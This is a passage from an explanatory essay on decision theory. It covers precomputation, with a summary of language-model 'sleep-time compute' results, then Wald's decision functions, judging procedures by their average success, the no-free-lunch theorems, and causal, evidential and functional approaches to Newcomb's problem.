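Their original theory assumes that the animal knows its environment fully. Antonov and Dayan extend it to uncertain environments, using the example of two slot machines, one that pays out 51% of the time and one whose rate is uncertain but averages 50%. If the agent treats both rates as known, it gains more from thinking about the 51% machine. If it accounts for what it could learn, it gains more from thinking about the uncertain machine, because it can keep playing that machine if it turns out to be better and leave it if it doesn't.

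### Language models that work before the question

Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep-time Compute*, tested precomputation with language models. A model often has a document, a codebase or an earlier conversation before the user asks anything. The researchers prompted models to draw inferences from this material in advance and rewrite it in a more useful form. The models then used the rewritten version to answer the user's question.

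To test this, they split mathematics problems into a background and a question. In one competition problem, Alice and Bob take turns removing either 1 or 4 tokens from a stack, Alice goes first, and whoever takes the last token wins. The question is how many stack sizes up to 2,024 let Bob force a win. Before seeing the question, a model can work out that Bob wins when the number of tokens leaves a remainder of 0 or 2 when divided by 5, so afterward it only has to count those numbers.

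Models with prepared material needed about a fifth as much computing after the question arrived to reach the same accuracy, both on school-level problems and on 60 competition problems. More preparation raised accuracy by up to 13% on the school problems and 18% on the competition problems. OpenAI's o1 gained little. But five rewritten versions of the background generally helped more than ten.

The fivefold saving doesn't count the tokens used to prepare. To include them, Lin and colleagues wrote more questions about each background and counted a token produced after the question as ten times as expensive as one produced before, because fast responses cost more to provide. At that ratio, ten tokens of preparation break even if they save one token later. With ten questions per background, the average cost per question fell by a factor of up to 2.5. With few questions, preparation compared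 less well on total cost. A smaller assumed price ratio would reduce the saving.

Preparation also helped more as questions became easier to predict from the background, which the researchers measured by the probability that another language model assigned to the question. But the more predictable questions were also much simpler, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of predictability. Every test also included a question about the background, whereas a real assistant may prepare for questions about a document that nobody asks about.

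When models could do a lot of computing after the question, those without preparation did slightly better on the school problems. Lin and colleagues suggest that the prepared notes contained distracting material. They saw a similar pattern in a software task that required changing at least three files, where they scored the model on whether it changed the right ones. Preparation cut the later computing by a factor of up to about 1.5 when the budget was small. With a large budget, the prepared model did worse than the unprepared one and tended to change too many files.

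*IdleSpec* (2026), a later paper on using idle time, includes sleep-time compute in its comparisons and traces one task. A model had to find a contributor to a software project who shared a name with a Chinese premier. Its prepared notes listed likely names, and it copied them into its searches until one matched. It answered correctly in two of three runs and gave up after 16 steps in the other. Although this is only one task, it shows that precomputed material can work as a list of guesses, which helps only if the list includes the right one.

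### Stale answers and crowded memory

A stored answer can go out of date before it is used. The haulier's rule for frosty mornings, for example, may be wrong once the council starts gritting the pass. In the example where calculating costs 2 in advance or 10 on demand, with a 30% chance of one use, suppose the stored answer has a 25% chance of being out of date when the agent needs it. If the agent notices and recalculates, the average gain from precomputing falls from 1 to 0.25. If the agent doesn't notice, it still avoids the cost of 10 but acts on a wrong answer, and precomputing loses on average if that mistake costs more than about 13.

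She can protect herself by storing an intermediate result instead of the final decision. If she writes down "open on 80% of frosty mornings", she can still use the figure after the price of flowers changes, whereas "take the pass" may no longer be right. This leaves her a little more to do on the morning, so she saves less work each time, but she can use the result in more situations. Horvitz likewise suggests that different problems may share a structure that a system could work out once and reuse.

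An agent with limited memory must choose which results to keep. Horvitz treats this as a knapsack problem, in which the value of a stored result is the chance of needing it times the improvement it would bring. A practical approximation is to keep the results with the most value per unit of memory. This rule can fail for unfinished work, because a half-solved problem may take up as much memory as a solved one while being worth little. The agent could then keep discarding its progress and starting again. Horvitz therefore judges unfinished work by what the finished answer would be worth.

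The agent also has to find the right stored answer each time. If retrieval reduces the saving per use from 10 to 6 in the same example, precomputing is no longer worthwhile. Heckerman and colleagues point out that an incomplete set of rules may contain several that fit the same case. For example, one rule might be to treat patients with a fever and no rash, and another to send home those with a fever and a cough. A patient with a fever, a cough and no rash fits both, so the designer has to decide in advance which rule takes priority.

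### Looking before leaping

An agent can use its idle time to prepare specific answers only to problems it has thought of. Horvitz proposes setting aside some probability for "something else", which stops the agent from overestimating how likely those problems are but doesn't give it anything specific to solve in advance.

Savage used two proverbs to describe the choice between planning ahead and waiting: "look before you leap", which his theory follows, and "you can cross that bridge when you come to it". At its extreme, looking before leaping means choosing a single plan for everything that might happen. In *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), Savage's son, Sam Savage, quotes his father's admission that people can't plan even a picnic or a game of chess this way.

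Savage therefore limited his theory to what he called small worlds. The economist Ken Binmore explains in *Making decisions in large worlds* that a world is small if one can always work out what to do in every situation before it arises, and large otherwise. Binmore (2017) reports in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that Savage thought it "preposterous" to apply the theory anywhere else.

An ideal reasoner in a small world saves nothing by calculating early, so it acts the same way whichever of the two proverbs it follows, unless someone else acts on a prediction of its choice. For a reasoner whose calculations use time or other resources, the precomputation formula offers a compromise by planning ahead only for problems where the expected saving exceeds the resources used. In a large world, the reasoner can do this only for problems it can foresee, and even for those its probabilities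 may be poor.

An agent that leaves some decisions for later should allow for that when it makes the earlier ones. Sezener and Dayan (2020), in *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS*, a paper on planning programs, give the example of an agent that must choose between two rooms, one with two boxes and the other with five, and then open one box. Each box contains an unknown sum drawn in the same way. The rooms are equally good if the agent has to pick a box blindly, but the room with five is better if it can look inside the boxes after choosing a room. For example, if each box is equally likely to hold £100 or nothing, either room is worth £50 to an agent that picks blindly. If the agent can look first, the room with two boxes is worth £75 and the room with five about £97.

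## Choosing a procedure by its average result over many problems

An agent that plans ahead chooses a rule covering every situation before it meets any of them. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed a general theory of such choices. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950) gives the example of a buyer who must accept or reject a batch of goods without knowing what share is defective. Checking every item would cost too much, so the buyer relies on a sample.

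A decision function is a decision procedure that also covers what to observe. For the buyer, it specifies how many items to check first and then, for every possible result, whether to accept the batch, reject it or check more. In Wald's formulation, the buyer chooses the whole function before checking anything.

### Comparing whole procedures

Wald judges a decision function by its risk, which is the expected loss from a wrong final decision plus the expected cost of the observations. The risk depends on the true state, such as the actual share of defective goods. One function is uniformly better than another if its risk is no higher in any state and lower in at least one.

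In one of his examples, a statistician takes nine measurements, each with random error, and has to say whether the true value is above or below zero. She could use their average or their median, the middle value. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is 0.5, the average gives the wrong answer about 7% of the time and the median about 11%. The average does at least as well at every other true value, so she has no reason to use the median.

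Most comparisons are less clear. Take the earlier example in which A pays £100 in state 1 and nothing in state 2, while B pays £60 in both, and add a free signal that points to the better act 80% of the time. The agent then has four procedures to choose from:

| Procedure | Expected payoff in state 1 | Expected payoff in state 2 | Average if the states are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take A | 100 | 0 | 50 |
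| Always take B | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Follow the signal | 92 | 48 | 70 |
| Do the opposite | 68 | 12 | 40 |

Following the signal is better than doing the opposite in every state, but it does worse than "always A" in state 1 and worse than "always B" in state 2. To choose among these three, the agent has to assign a probability to each state. Following the signal is best when the probability of state 1 is between about 27% and 86%. Below that range the agent should always take B, and above it always A.

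Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, calls the procedure with the lowest average risk under given probabilities the Bayes solution. He also found that minimizing average risk is closely linked to avoiding plainly inferior procedures. Rougier (2017), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, proves a version of this link for a finite number of states, where a procedure is a Bayes solution for some set of positive probabilities if and only if no other procedure is uniformly better.

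A statistician can use this result to learn that some procedure is better than hers without learning which one. Rougier notes that she could still defend using her own, though he advises against making this argument to a client. She would also have a good reason to pay someone who could identify the better procedure.

### Why the best acts make up the best procedure

Choosing a whole procedure looks much harder than choosing an act. But if the payoff depends only on the state and the act, the agent can find the best procedure by finding the best act for each observation. Let y be what the agent will observe, and let δ be a procedure that assigns the act δ(y) to each possible y. The proof, which follows Rougier's with utilities in place of losses, has four steps:

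1. The expected utility of δ is Σ_y Σₛ P(y, s) · u(δ(y), s).
2. Since P(y, s) = P(y) · P(s | y), this equals Σ_y P(y) · [Σₛ P(s | y) · u(δ(y), s)].
3. The part in square brackets is the expected utility of the act δ(y) for an agent that has just observed y. It can't be higher than the expected utility of the best act after y.
4. The act assigned to one observation doesn't appear in the brackets for any other, so the agent can choose each act separately. Assigning the best act to every observation makes every bracket as large as possible, and so makes the whole sum as large as possible.

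Assigning an inferior act to any observation with a positive probability lowers a procedure's sum. The best procedure can therefore recommend an inferior act only after an observation the agent was certain it would not make.

The A/B example agrees with the proof. The earlier calculations for an 80% oracle showed that the best act is always the one the signal indicates, and following the signal also has the highest average result of the four procedures.

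Rougier calls the result astounding because it makes an apparently intractable problem simple. With two acts and twenty possible observations there are more than a million procedures, but the agent only has to compare the two acts once for each observation. Evans (2026), in *Theory of Statistical Inference*, proves the same result for procedures that may pick an act at random. Randomising can't help, because the average value of several acts is never higher than the value of the best one.

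### How the cost of calculating breaks the match

The proof leaves out the computation needed to work out what to do. Wald's risk includes the cost of observations but not of calculations, and when Rougier compares two rules, he assumes that both take about the same resources to compute. When procedures require different amounts of computation, the one that finds the best act every time may be a poor choice.

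Suppose an agent has 100 problems, 90 of them easy and ten hard. A correct answer pays £10 and a wrong one pays nothing. The agent has a free rule of thumb that solves every easy problem and no hard ones. It can also calculate the correct answer to any problem for £5, or buy it from an oracle for £4.

| Procedure | Average per problem |
|---|---|
| Use the rule of thumb on everything | £9.00 |
| Calculate everything | £5.00 |
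| Buy every answer | £6.00 |
| Use the rule of thumb on easy problems and calculate hard ones | £9.50 |
| Use the rule of thumb on easy problems and buy answers to hard ones | £9.60 |

If the agent can't tell which problems are hard, it should use the rule of thumb on all of them, although it will get ten answers wrong. Calculating everything finds the best answer to all 100 problems but has the lowest average payoff in the table. Getting more answers right no longer guarantees a higher average, because the payoff now depends on how the agent found its answer as well as on the answer.

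If the agent can recognise hard problems for free, the best procedure includes a rule for when to buy. The best procedure and the best act then match again, provided calculating and buying count as acts. On a problem the agent has recognised as hard, buying is worth £6, calculating £5 and the rule of thumb nothing, so buying is both the best act and part of the best procedure.

Recognising hard problems is rarely free or perfect. If checking whether a problem is hard costs 60p, the agent gains nothing by checking. If it has only a warning sign, it should buy an answer when the sign makes the problem more than 40% likely to be hard, because the rule of thumb is then worth less than £6. A sign that appears on every hard problem and half of the easy ones raises the probability only to 18%, so the agent should ignore it. Buying an answer whenever this sign appeared would reduce the agent's average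 to £7.80.

The example also shows how much it is worth to learn a procedure instead of an answer. An agent that uses the rule of thumb on all 100 problems would gain £60 in total if someone taught it to recognise the hard ones, so it should pay up to £60 for the lesson. If it had only one problem to solve, the lesson would be worth 60p.

An agent that considers one problem at a time can also undervalue an expense that helps with many. Suppose a £30 course would let the agent solve every hard problem at no further cost. Taking it raises the average to £9.70, the best of any procedure so far. But if the agent considers only its first hard problem, the course appears to lose £20, while buying the answer gains £6. To see that the course is worthwhile, the agent has to include its benefit on later problems.

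### Testing ways of deciding by their success

The average result seems the obvious standard for judging a procedure in the 100 problems. *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene, 2018) argues that philosophers should judge theories of rational choice in the same way, and compares this to testing a medicine. A pharmacist changes only the treatment and observes how patients do. A decision theorist can run a similar test in thought, by varying either the act or the theory the agent uses to choose acts, and working out the average result from the description of the problem.

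Descriptions of decision problems usually give an agent's beliefs, but beliefs alone don't determine an average payoff. Greene therefore imagines that the agent's probabilities match the actual chances, and averages the payoff over many repetitions. If the haulier is 80% confident that the pass is open, the test uses a long run of mornings, with the pass open on 80% of them.

The main argument for this standard is that being rational should not keep people from getting what they want. False beliefs, limited abilities and bad luck can, but Greene finds it odd to add rationality to the list. If two groups of agents have the same goals, beliefs, abilities and luck, and one regularly does better, its way of deciding seems more rational.

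Greene was inspired by the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked people to name heads or tails and offered them a prize if a partner in another room named the same side. According to Greene, players who follow standard game theory pick at random and win half the time. Most people say "heads". If nine in ten do, a random pair will match 82% of the time. Schelling concluded that the rule that works best is rational, whether or not anyone can derive it from axioms.

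Testing acts can favor a different choice from testing theories. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has already paid the agent a large sum if it predicted that the agent would turn down a small one. Taking the small sum always leaves the agent richer by that amount than turning it down would. But agents whose theory requires turning it down tend to end up much richer than agents whose theory requires taking it. Greene accepts that someone who cares only about the effects of acts can consistently say that rational agents end up poorer here. The argument from success therefore has force only for people who already find that conclusion hard to accept.

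People who use a theory can also do badly for reasons unrelated to its merits. If a demon killed everyone who used a certain theory, their deaths wouldn't be evidence against it, just as poisoning patients who took a flu treatment wouldn't show that the treatment is ineffective. Greene therefore excludes problems whose rewards depend on which theory the agent uses. Newcomb's problem is still allowed because the predictor responds to the choice it expects, not the reasoning behind it.

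The test also assumes unlimited thinking when the reasoner is ideal. Greene drops that assumption for a limited reasoner and specifies a set of problems, the agent's abilities and a time limit. The theory with the higher weighted average of success is better. Greene adds that an act has the same results whatever process selects it, so the best act for a limited agent is also the best for an ideal one. Only a test of procedures can show that calculating everything is a bad way to approach the 100 problems.

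### Advice and design

Another argument for judging procedures is based on the purpose of decision theory. On the advice stance, a decision theory helps someone who already faces a particular choice, with particular information and acts available. On the design stance, it helps someone decide how to build an agent that will face many choices, and a good design does well across a broad range of them.

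The two stances suggest different definitions of a decision problem. For an adviser, the problem is the agent's information and its available acts. For a designer, it is a function that takes a decision procedure and returns a world, meaning everything that happens when an agent with that procedure is in the situation. The function may involve chance and may call the procedure several times, including on situations that never arise, but it has no access to the procedure's internal workings.

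The designer's definition lets us check whether an agent could be in the situation. In the smoking lesion, a standard example, Susan enjoys smoking and believes that smoking doesn't cause cancer and that a hidden condition causes both. Greene argues that she should smoke, since neither her choice nor her theory affects whether she has the condition.

Suppose a quarter of the population smokes, and half of the smokers and a tenth of the non-smokers have the condition. Then a fifth of the population has it. If everyone instead used a procedure that always chooses to smoke, and the condition stayed as common as before, only a fifth of smokers would have it. An agent that still believed half of smokers have it would be wrong about agents like itself.

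The design stance therefore also requires calibration. The probabilities given to an agent in a problem must match what actually happens when an agent with its procedure faces that problem. Otherwise, an agent could do badly because it was misinformed, and its procedure would be wrongly blamed. Two procedures can be fairly compared on a problem only if the problem is calibrated for both.

Calibration can be defined more loosely or more strictly. The looser definition requires an agent's probabilities after an observation to match what happens in the cases where the observation is true. The stricter definition also counts each time the procedure is run on an imagined observation, so the agent has to allow for the possibility that what it seems to see isn't real. The looser definition admits more problems in which a predictor imagines how the agent would react to something that may never happen,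 and judging by the whole procedure matters most in those problems.

The philosopher David Lewis thought, reasonably, that decision theory should also advise people who don't fully know how they choose. Requiring calibration would exclude many of them. Real agents can also stay badly mistaken for a long time, even if they learn from evidence by standard methods. Calibration seems most useful as a condition for a fair comparison. Most decisions are made without it, so a designer still has to ask how a procedure performs when its information is wrong.

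### Who chooses the problems and their weights

Wald calls the class of possible states a datum of the problem, meaning the theory takes it as given. Someone has to supply it, and the choice can determine which procedure does better. With ten hard problems in a hundred, the rule of thumb averages £9 and calculating everything averages £5. With sixty hard problems, the rule of thumb averages £4. A person selling calculations could therefore make them look better by testing mostly on hard problems.

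Some comparisons between procedures don't depend on the mix of problems. If the agent can recognise hard problems for free, buying answers only to those does at least as well as both the rule of thumb and calculating everything, however many problems are hard. An agent that is unsure what it will face should look for a procedure that does at least as well as the others on any mix before arguing about how to weight the problems. Such a procedure may not exist, and Greene suspects that no theory does best on every fair problem.

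In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Clifton and a co-author argue that good performance by itself offers very little guidance. One of several meanings they consider is avoiding procedures that are certain to do worse than some alternative. This excludes little. Of the four procedures for A and B, for example, it rules out only "do the opposite".

Another possible meaning is doing well in the long run. Some learning methods approach the best possible performance if the agent can keep trying different strategies and observing the results. But Clifton and a co-author point out that this is little help to an agent that can't observe the outcomes it cares about, or that could make a mistake it can't undo.

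A third is a good past record. Going with one's gut may work for judging people but not for picking shares, so a method's good record on one kind of problem supports using it on another only if the same causes are at work in both. One can't justify believing that they are by citing only the record of one's earlier beliefs, because that record too is relevant only if the same causes are still at work. Clifton and the co-author conclude that agents also need principles they accept for other reasons, such as giving more weight to simpler hypotheses.

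This seems right, but it matters more in some cases than in others. The haulier has recorded years of mornings in her logbook and has good reason to think next winter will be similar. Her weights involve some judgement, but they are hardly arbitrary, and she can learn a great deal by averaging with them. Someone designing a procedure for problems that nobody has met yet has much less evidence, so a claim to have found the best one is only as reliable as the guess about what those problems will be like.

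### What the no-free-lunch theorems imply

The most extreme choice of weights treats every conceivable problem as equally likely. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Search* (Wolpert and Macready) proves that all algorithms that look for the highest or lowest value of a function perform exactly the same when averaged over all possible functions. As *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) explains, better performance on one class of problems is therefore offset by worse performance on another.

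A small case shows why. Each of three boxes holds either £1 or nothing, which gives eight equally likely arrangements. An agent may open two boxes and succeeds if it finds at least one pound. Whichever box it opens first, it finds a pound in four of the eight arrangements. Whichever box it opens second, it finds a pound there in two of the remaining four. Every way of searching therefore succeeds in six of the eight arrangements.

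The result depends on which functions are in the class and how they are weighted. Igel and Toussaint state that search algorithms that never look in the same place twice all have the same average if and only if every function in the class is equally likely and the class is closed under permutation. A class is closed under permutation if swapping the values between places in any of its functions always gives a function in the class.

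The condition holds if exactly one of the three boxes holds a pound and each box is equally likely to hold it. An agent that opens one box then succeeds a third of the time, whichever box it picks. The condition fails if the pound is never in the third box, because moving the pound there gives an arrangement outside the class. If the pound is equally likely to be in the first or second box, opening either of those succeeds half the time, and opening the third never succeeds.

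Looking for a good general procedure can still be worthwhile despite these theorems. McDermott (2019), in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore “No Free Lunch” Theorems*, argues that many researchers still misunderstand them, and collects arguments against using them to draw conclusions about real problems. In the example with eight arrangements, the agent learns nothing about the other boxes from what it finds in one. An agent that gave equal weight to every possible problem would have to treat all its experience this way. It would have no reason to expect frost to affect the pass tomorrow as it did last week, and few people have beliefs like that.

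Wolpert and Macready conclude in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* that a search has to use knowledge of the particular problem to do better than chance. The theorems therefore allow one procedure to be much better than another on the problems an agent expects. But they rule out calling any procedure best without an assumption about which problems are likely, so a buyer should ask which problems the seller averaged over.

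### When a good average doesn't justify an act

Even when the class of problems and the weights are right, a procedure's good average may not be a reason to follow it in the case at hand. Suppose the agent with the rule of thumb happens to notice that its thirty-seventh problem is hard. The average of £9 is no reason to use the rule there, because the agent can buy the answer and gain £6 without affecting the other 99 problems. A procedure that includes this exception has a higher average, so the agent doesn't have to choose between a good procedure and a good act.

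The agent needs to be right that the case is an exception. People who override a rule whenever a case feels special may do worse than people who always follow it, as in the example where the warning sign appeared on half of the easy problems. But even in that example, following the best procedure is also the best act, because a problem with the warning sign is still probably easy.

When the agent can't recognise a hard problem, the rule of thumb is still the best procedure available, even though it gives the wrong answer to that problem. It seems harmless to say that the agent decided well but answered wrongly. Some philosophers would extend this to every conflict between acts and procedures, and treat "which act is best?" and "which procedure is best?" as separate questions.

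Defenders of the design stance object that an agent's decisions normally serve a common purpose. If a theory recommends a procedure and then, at each choice, recommends abandoning it, the agent's decisions will work against one another. This objection is weak in the 100 problems, where buying one answer leaves the payoffs from the others unchanged. It is much stronger when being disposed to make an exception would reduce the agent's payoffs in other cases, because the gain from the exception is then only part of its effect.

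## When a decision must be settled before a prediction is made

In Newcomb's problem, an agent disposed to make an exception loses far more than the exception could gain. A predictor with an excellent record sets out two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only B. The predictor has already put the million in B if it expected the agent to take only B, and left B empty if it expected the agent to take both.

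The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Neal (2026) observes in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that 57 years of debate have not led to a consensus.

### Two ways to calculate the best choice

Evidential decision theory weights each outcome by its probability given that the agent performs the act. Suppose the predictor is right with probability q whichever choice the agent makes, and each dollar is worth one unit of utility. Taking only B has an expected utility of q × 1,000,000, while taking both has 1,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000,000. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, these expected utilities are 900,000 and 101,000, so the agent should take only B.

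Causal decision theory evaluates an act only by what it would cause, and nothing the agent does now can change what is in B. If p is the agent's probability that B is full, taking only B is worth p × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is better by $1,000 whatever p is. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) makes this argument easy to see by wording the problem so that the agent gets the contents of the large box no matter what and decides only whether to take the small sum as well.

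On the evidential calculation, taking only B is better whenever q is above 50.05%, so the predictor doesn't have to be nearly perfect. Neal therefore argues that Newcomb problems could arise in realistic situations, and that in those cases it is rational to take both boxes.

### What a causal reasoner would pay on Thursday

Barnett quotes a version of the problem with dates in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*. On Friday, a psychologist predicts whether a woman will accept $1,000 from him the following Monday. If he expects her to refuse, he pays $1,000,000 into her bank account. On Monday, he stops her in the street and offers her the $1,000. Refusing it corresponds to taking only B.

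Suppose she is a causal reasoner, and on Thursday someone offers to bind her to refuse. Binding oneself now to a later act, so that one won't reconsider it, is called precommitment. If she is bound, she gets the million with probability q. If she isn't, she knows she will accept the $1,000, and she gets the million only if the psychologist makes a mistake. The most she should pay is the difference:

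q × 1,000,000 − [1,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000,000] = (2q − 1) × 1,000,000 − 1,000

This is $799,000 if the psychologist is right 90% of the time, and $999,000 if he is always right. The offer loses its value once he has made his prediction:

| When she binds herself to refuse | What this causes | Value at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday | The psychologist will probably expect a refusal and deposit the million | $799,000 |
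| Saturday | She goes without the $1,000 on Monday | −$1,000 |

The formula assumes that the predictor is equally accurate for bound and unbound people. If he predicted bound people perfectly and unbound people with 90% accuracy, binding would be worth $899,000 to the person bound.

Unlimited computing power would not save her the money. Barnett assumes an agent that has it, and that agent pays because it knows on Thursday exactly what it will do on Monday. Causal decision theory recommends binding on Thursday, because that influences the prediction, and accepting on Monday, because by then the choice can no longer affect the prediction.

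### Learning the best procedure and being held to it

An oracle could offer to tell her on Thursday that refusing is the best procedure. If she is an ideal reasoner, she already knows this and should pay nothing to hear it. Hearing it wouldn't stop her from accepting the $1,000 on Monday, and the psychologist would take that into account, so she needs the binding.

A person who can't calculate everything may be in the opposite position. Suppose he would stick to the best procedure if he knew it, but can't work it out in time and would otherwise accept the $1,000. He needs only to learn the answer before Friday. The table shows what each kind of help is worth on Thursday, again at 90% accuracy.

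| Agent | Learning the best procedure | Being bound to it once it is known |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal causal reasoner | $0 | $799,000 |
| Ideal reasoner that always follows the best procedure | $0 | $0 |
| Limited reasoner that would follow it but doesn't know it | $799,000 | $0 |

If the limited reasoner hears the answer on Saturday and the psychologist didn't foresee this, the reasoner loses $1,000 by following it. An oracle that names the best procedure should therefore also say when the agent has to adopt it.

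### Paying to commit in a game

The philosopher Edward McClennen described a game in which a player gains by paying to commit. Yudkowsky uses it to ask what we can learn from the payment about how the player decides. In the game, Row chooses D or No-D, then Column chooses U or No-U.

| | Column plays No-U | Column plays U |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays No-D | Row 4, Column 3 | Row 1, Column 4 |
| Row plays D | Row 3, Column 1 | Row 2, Column 2 |

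Whatever Row does, Column gets one more by playing U. Row expects this and plays D, so each gets 2, although both would prefer the top-left outcome, where Row gets 4 and Column gets 3. If Column can commit to No-U, Row will play No-D. McClennen supposes that committing lowers Column's payoff, perhaps from 3 to 2.8. That is still better than 2, and Column should commit as long as doing so lowers the payoff by less than 1.

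The commitment works only if Row knows about it. If Column privately decides to play No-U, Row will still play D, and Column will get 1. Yudkowsky adds that Column would do better to commit to playing No-U only if Row plays No-D. Playing D would then earn Row 2 instead of 3, which gives Row a stronger reason to cooperate.

### Whether having to pay reveals a defect

McClennen thought it better to be resolute and carry out one's plans than to spend resources on binding oneself to them, as Ulysses had to when he was tied to the mast. Yudkowsky argues that it is better still to decide in a way that gives the same answer at every time, so that the agent needs neither restraints nor willpower to follow its plan.

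Suppose the causal reasoner pays $50,000 on Thursday to bind herself. With a psychologist who is right 90% of the time, she averages $850,000, while someone who just refuses the $1,000 on Monday averages $900,000. The psychologist's payout depends on what they do, not on when they decided to do it. Paying leaves her better off than staying unbound, but a different way of deciding would have given her the same benefit for free. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign of a defect in causal decision theory. He is more cautious about McClennen's game, where Row may be unable to tell what Column will do unless Column takes some visible step.

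A causal theorist can reply that her preferences never changed. On both days she would rather have $1,001,000 than $1,000,000. She paid to influence the psychologist, whereas Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he expected to want something different later. And someone who commits on Thursday causes the deposit, while someone who refuses on Monday only receives it. Yudkowsky acknowledges that this is the root of the disagreement. He answers that people make decisions for the sake of outcomes, so a difference in causes shouldn't matter if the outcome is the same.

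He applies the same test to evidential decision theory. In a case he calls Newcomb's Soda, an experimenter gives each participant one of two sodas at random. One produces an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream and earns the participant $1,000,000. The other produces a desire for vanilla and earns nothing. Anyone who then eats vanilla gets an extra $1,000. In the past, 90% of those who chose each flavour had drunk the matching soda.

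After drinking, an evidential reasoner chooses chocolate, because this is evidence of having drunk the lucrative soda. Before drinking, it would prefer to commit to vanilla, since a commitment made then is no evidence of which soda it will get. It should pay up to $1,000 to make that commitment. An evidential reasoner therefore also pays to restrain itself, though the stakes are much lower. When Yudkowsky put both problems to four friends, three chose only box B and all four chose vanilla. Neither theory recommends both choices. Four people is a very small sample, but their answers match what an agent would commit to in advance.

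Wanting to decide differently isn't always a sign of a defect. Someone would have good reason to choose alphabetically for a day if a superintelligence threatened to kill her daughter otherwise. Like Greene, Yudkowsky therefore excludes problems whose payoffs depend on how the agent reaches its choice. Nozick's original version of Newcomb's problem violates this restriction slightly, because his predictor leaves box B empty if it expects the agent to toss a coin.

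For problems that meet the restriction, Yudkowsky describes an agent called Gloria. She calculates the average payoff of being the sort of agent that makes each choice, then makes the choice with the highest average. A causal reasoner that could commit itself to a choice on Thursday for free would do equally well. But if neither hears about the problem until Monday, Gloria averages $900,000 and the causal reasoner averages $101,000.

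### The causal theorists' defence

People who take only B sometimes taunt those who take both by asking why, if they are so smart, they aren't rich. Lewis (1981), in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, answers that they never had the chance to be, because before they chose, the predictor had already reserved the million for people who would choose irrationally. In *Riches and Rationality*, a character named Chloe tells a richer player that comparing their winnings is unfair: "you had more money in front of you!"

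Suppose 1,000 people take only B, 1,000 take both, and the predictor is right about 90% of each group.

| | B is full | B is empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only B | 900 people get $1,000,000 | 100 people get nothing | $900,000 |
| Take both | 100 people get $1,001,000 | 900 people get $1,000 | $101,000 |

Among people with the same money in front of them, those who take both boxes always do better than those who take only B. People who take only B do better on average because most of them faced a full box. To a causal theorist, comparing these averages is like judging two investors by their final wealth when one started with a fortune.

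A causal reasoner may still envy the richer group. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher James Joyce, who says that she can wish she were the type to refuse the $1,000. She is then wishing for the options that type gets, and can still think that anyone with those options should take the extra money.

Lewis found that even the claim that a predictor can make irrational people rich is open to dispute. He imagines a predictor who announces that he will leave a million for anyone he expects to make the choice that evidential decision theory calls irrational. If people believe him, making that choice becomes excellent news, so the theory now calls it rational, and the announcement contradicts itself. Someone who accepts the theory can therefore consistently deny that a predictor could announce such a policy and carry it out. Lewis still favored taking both boxes, but concluded with regret that the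 argument was a standoff. That seems fair, and it means that his paper defends causal decision theory against the taunt that its followers end up poorer, without giving its opponents a reason to change sides.

### The same calculation in two places

Timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2010, treats a decision as the output of a computation that may also run elsewhere. Two calculators given the same sum must show the same answer, even though neither display causes the other. The prediction and the choice are connected in the same way if the predictor ran the agent's own reasoning to make the prediction. An agent that considers what would follow from each possible output of its reasoning will take only B, even on Monday.

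*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) develops the idea. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) describes the agent as considering which output of its decision function, rather than which physical action, would lead to the best outcome.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) illustrates the motive with two identical programs that play the prisoner's dilemma against each other. Each scores 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it scores 3 and the other scores 0. A causal reasoner assigns a fixed probability p to the other program cooperating, so it values cooperating at 2p and defecting at 2p + 1. It therefore defects, its copy does the same, and each scores 1.

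What the programmer should do depends on when she can edit the code. If someone has already copied the program and she can change only one copy, she should make it defect. If she is writing the code before the copying, she should make it cooperate, since both copies will then score 2. Cooperating is still better if the copies are imperfect and the other program makes the same choice only 90% of the time, because it averages 1.8 and defecting averages 1.2.

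This explains why someone might refuse the $1,000 on Monday without being bound, but it depends on the predictor using the agent's reasoning. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill points out that a predictor could do better than chance just by asking where people come from, if Scots tend to take one box and the English two. Functional decision theory would then seem to recommend taking both boxes, although the evidential argument for taking one is unchanged. MacAskill also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two machines run the same computation. For example, a foreign calculator might put a minus sign in front of every positive answer. Whether it does the same sum as an ordinary calculator depends on what its users take the sign to mean.

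A further difficulty resembles the one about impossible states. To judge an output it won't produce, the agent has to suppose that a mathematical function has a value other than its actual one. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, notes that any claim follows from a mathematical falsehood, so ordinary logic can't be used to work out what would be in the box under that supposition. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves treat this as an open problem. Until someone solves it, their theory gives a clear answer when the predictor runs an exact copy of the agent, but often gives no definite answer otherwise.

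### When both boxes are transparent

In the transparent version of the problem, as *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) defines it, the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor puts the million in B if and only if it predicts that the agent would take only B after seeing the million there.

An evidential reasoner now takes both boxes too. Once it has seen the million, leaving the $1,000 behind would tell it nothing new about what B contains. But it would have been better off, on average, as an agent that leaves the $1,000. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time about what an agent would do on seeing a full box:

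| Procedure | Average |
|---|---|
| Take only B if it is full, and both boxes if B is empty | 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 1,000 = $900,100 |
| Always take both | 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = $101,000 |

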